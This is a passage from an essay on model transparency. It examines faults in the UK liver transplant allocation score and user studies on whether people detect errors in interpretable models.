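Every weight in the two equations looks sensible. Higher bilirubin shortens predicted survival in both, and additional tumours also shorten it. But at a bilirubin level of 62, the first equation predicts that a patient without cancer will live 2.0 years without a transplant, while the second predicts 2.6 years for a patient with one tumour. If a transplant would extend either patient's survival to 4.5 years, the score, which is the number of years gained, is 2.5 without cancer and only 1.9 with it. A doctor could approve each equation separately and miss this fault. Narayanan and colleagues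 say that finding it required simulating patients.

Some clinicians defended the score. According to a reader's comment on Narayanan and colleagues' essay, *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm* (Prasad, Hakeem and colleagues, 2023) replied that young patients with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. That could explain why patients with cancer in the records lived longer while they waited. But it doesn't justify predicting that a patient with a failing liver will survive longer because she also has cancer, much as the asthma records didn't justify sending patients with asthma home. A revision in 2022 corrected the bias against patients with cancer.

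A second fault was in how the score was defined. Suppose a 30-year-old could expect to live 3.5 of the next five years without a transplant, and a 60-year-old 2 years. With a transplant, both could expect 4.5. Their scores are the years gained, 1.0 and 2.5, so the older patient comes first, even if a transplant would give the younger one several more decades. Narayanan and colleagues report that expected survival after a transplant is about 4.5 years for most patient groups, so the score mainly measures how soon someone would die without one. They also report that a 2024 study in *The Lancet* confirmed a severe bias against younger patients.

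A patient group had warned about the five-year limit in 2015, three years before the scheme began. Its members could see the problem without knowing the weights, because the description of what the score would predict included the limit. Narayanan and colleagues argue that people generally pay too much attention to a model's list of features and too little to the outcome it predicts. But they accept that the score saves more lives than the system it replaced.

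It's debatable how transparent the score ever was. Outsiders knew enough about the formula that a surgeon, Ewen Harrison, and his team could build an online calculator. Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, used it to discover the age bias, after the health service had repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand the algorithm. But the current allocation policy, NHSBT's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), lists 16 patient characteristics and 6 donor characteristics without giving their weights. In PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups were still asking for peer review of the calculation and a transparent account of it. The case is therefore better evidence about regression models with many features than about a short table that anyone can check.

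### Experts who inspect a model before it is used

Defenders of transparent models can reply that most of these experiments test the wrong task. The main purpose of displaying a model is to let people who know the subject examine it before it affects anyone, not to help a layperson price an apartment in a minute.

In the apartment study, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues needed cases that the model would get badly wrong. They looked at its weights, saw that it placed an unreasonable value on extra bathrooms, and designed apartments to exploit this. They mention this kind of debugging as one of several reasons to want visible weights. The participants saw the same two weights but had a different task, and the researchers had given them no reason to look for faults.

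The apartment experiments compared showing people a model's weights with showing them a prediction and no explanation. The results suggest that showing the weights by default can do harm, but they don't show whether a transparent model is better or worse than a black box with a post-hoc explanation. Kaur and colleagues made that comparison and found that the GAM did better, while Bell and colleagues found no such advantage for simple models. The studies used different models, displays and tasks, so neither result is conclusive for every kind of transparent model.

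Kaur and colleagues' findings are harder for defenders of transparent models to dismiss, because the participants checked models as part of their job and most still missed the planted faults. However, most were unfamiliar with the census data, whereas the doctors who questioned the asthma rule knew a great deal about pneumonia. Experience also seemed to help, since survey participants who had used machine learning for longer read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. These results were exploratory, and some very experienced participants saw nothing wrong even with the rearranged feature names.

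All these tasks were also short. The survey took about 44 minutes on average, and both Kaur's and Poursabzi-Sangdeh's teams say longer studies might get different results. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard every day could learn where it goes wrong, or could stop looking at the weights.

A fairer test of the defenders' claim would give doctors or loan officers several days with a faulty model from their own field. One group would see the model's weights, while another could only enter invented cases and look at the predictions. The second group might do well, since Attia and colleagues found the liver score's cancer fault by entering simulated patients, and Meredith found its age bias with a calculator. They needed access to the score, which a company with a secret formula could refuse, but they didn't have to read the weights.
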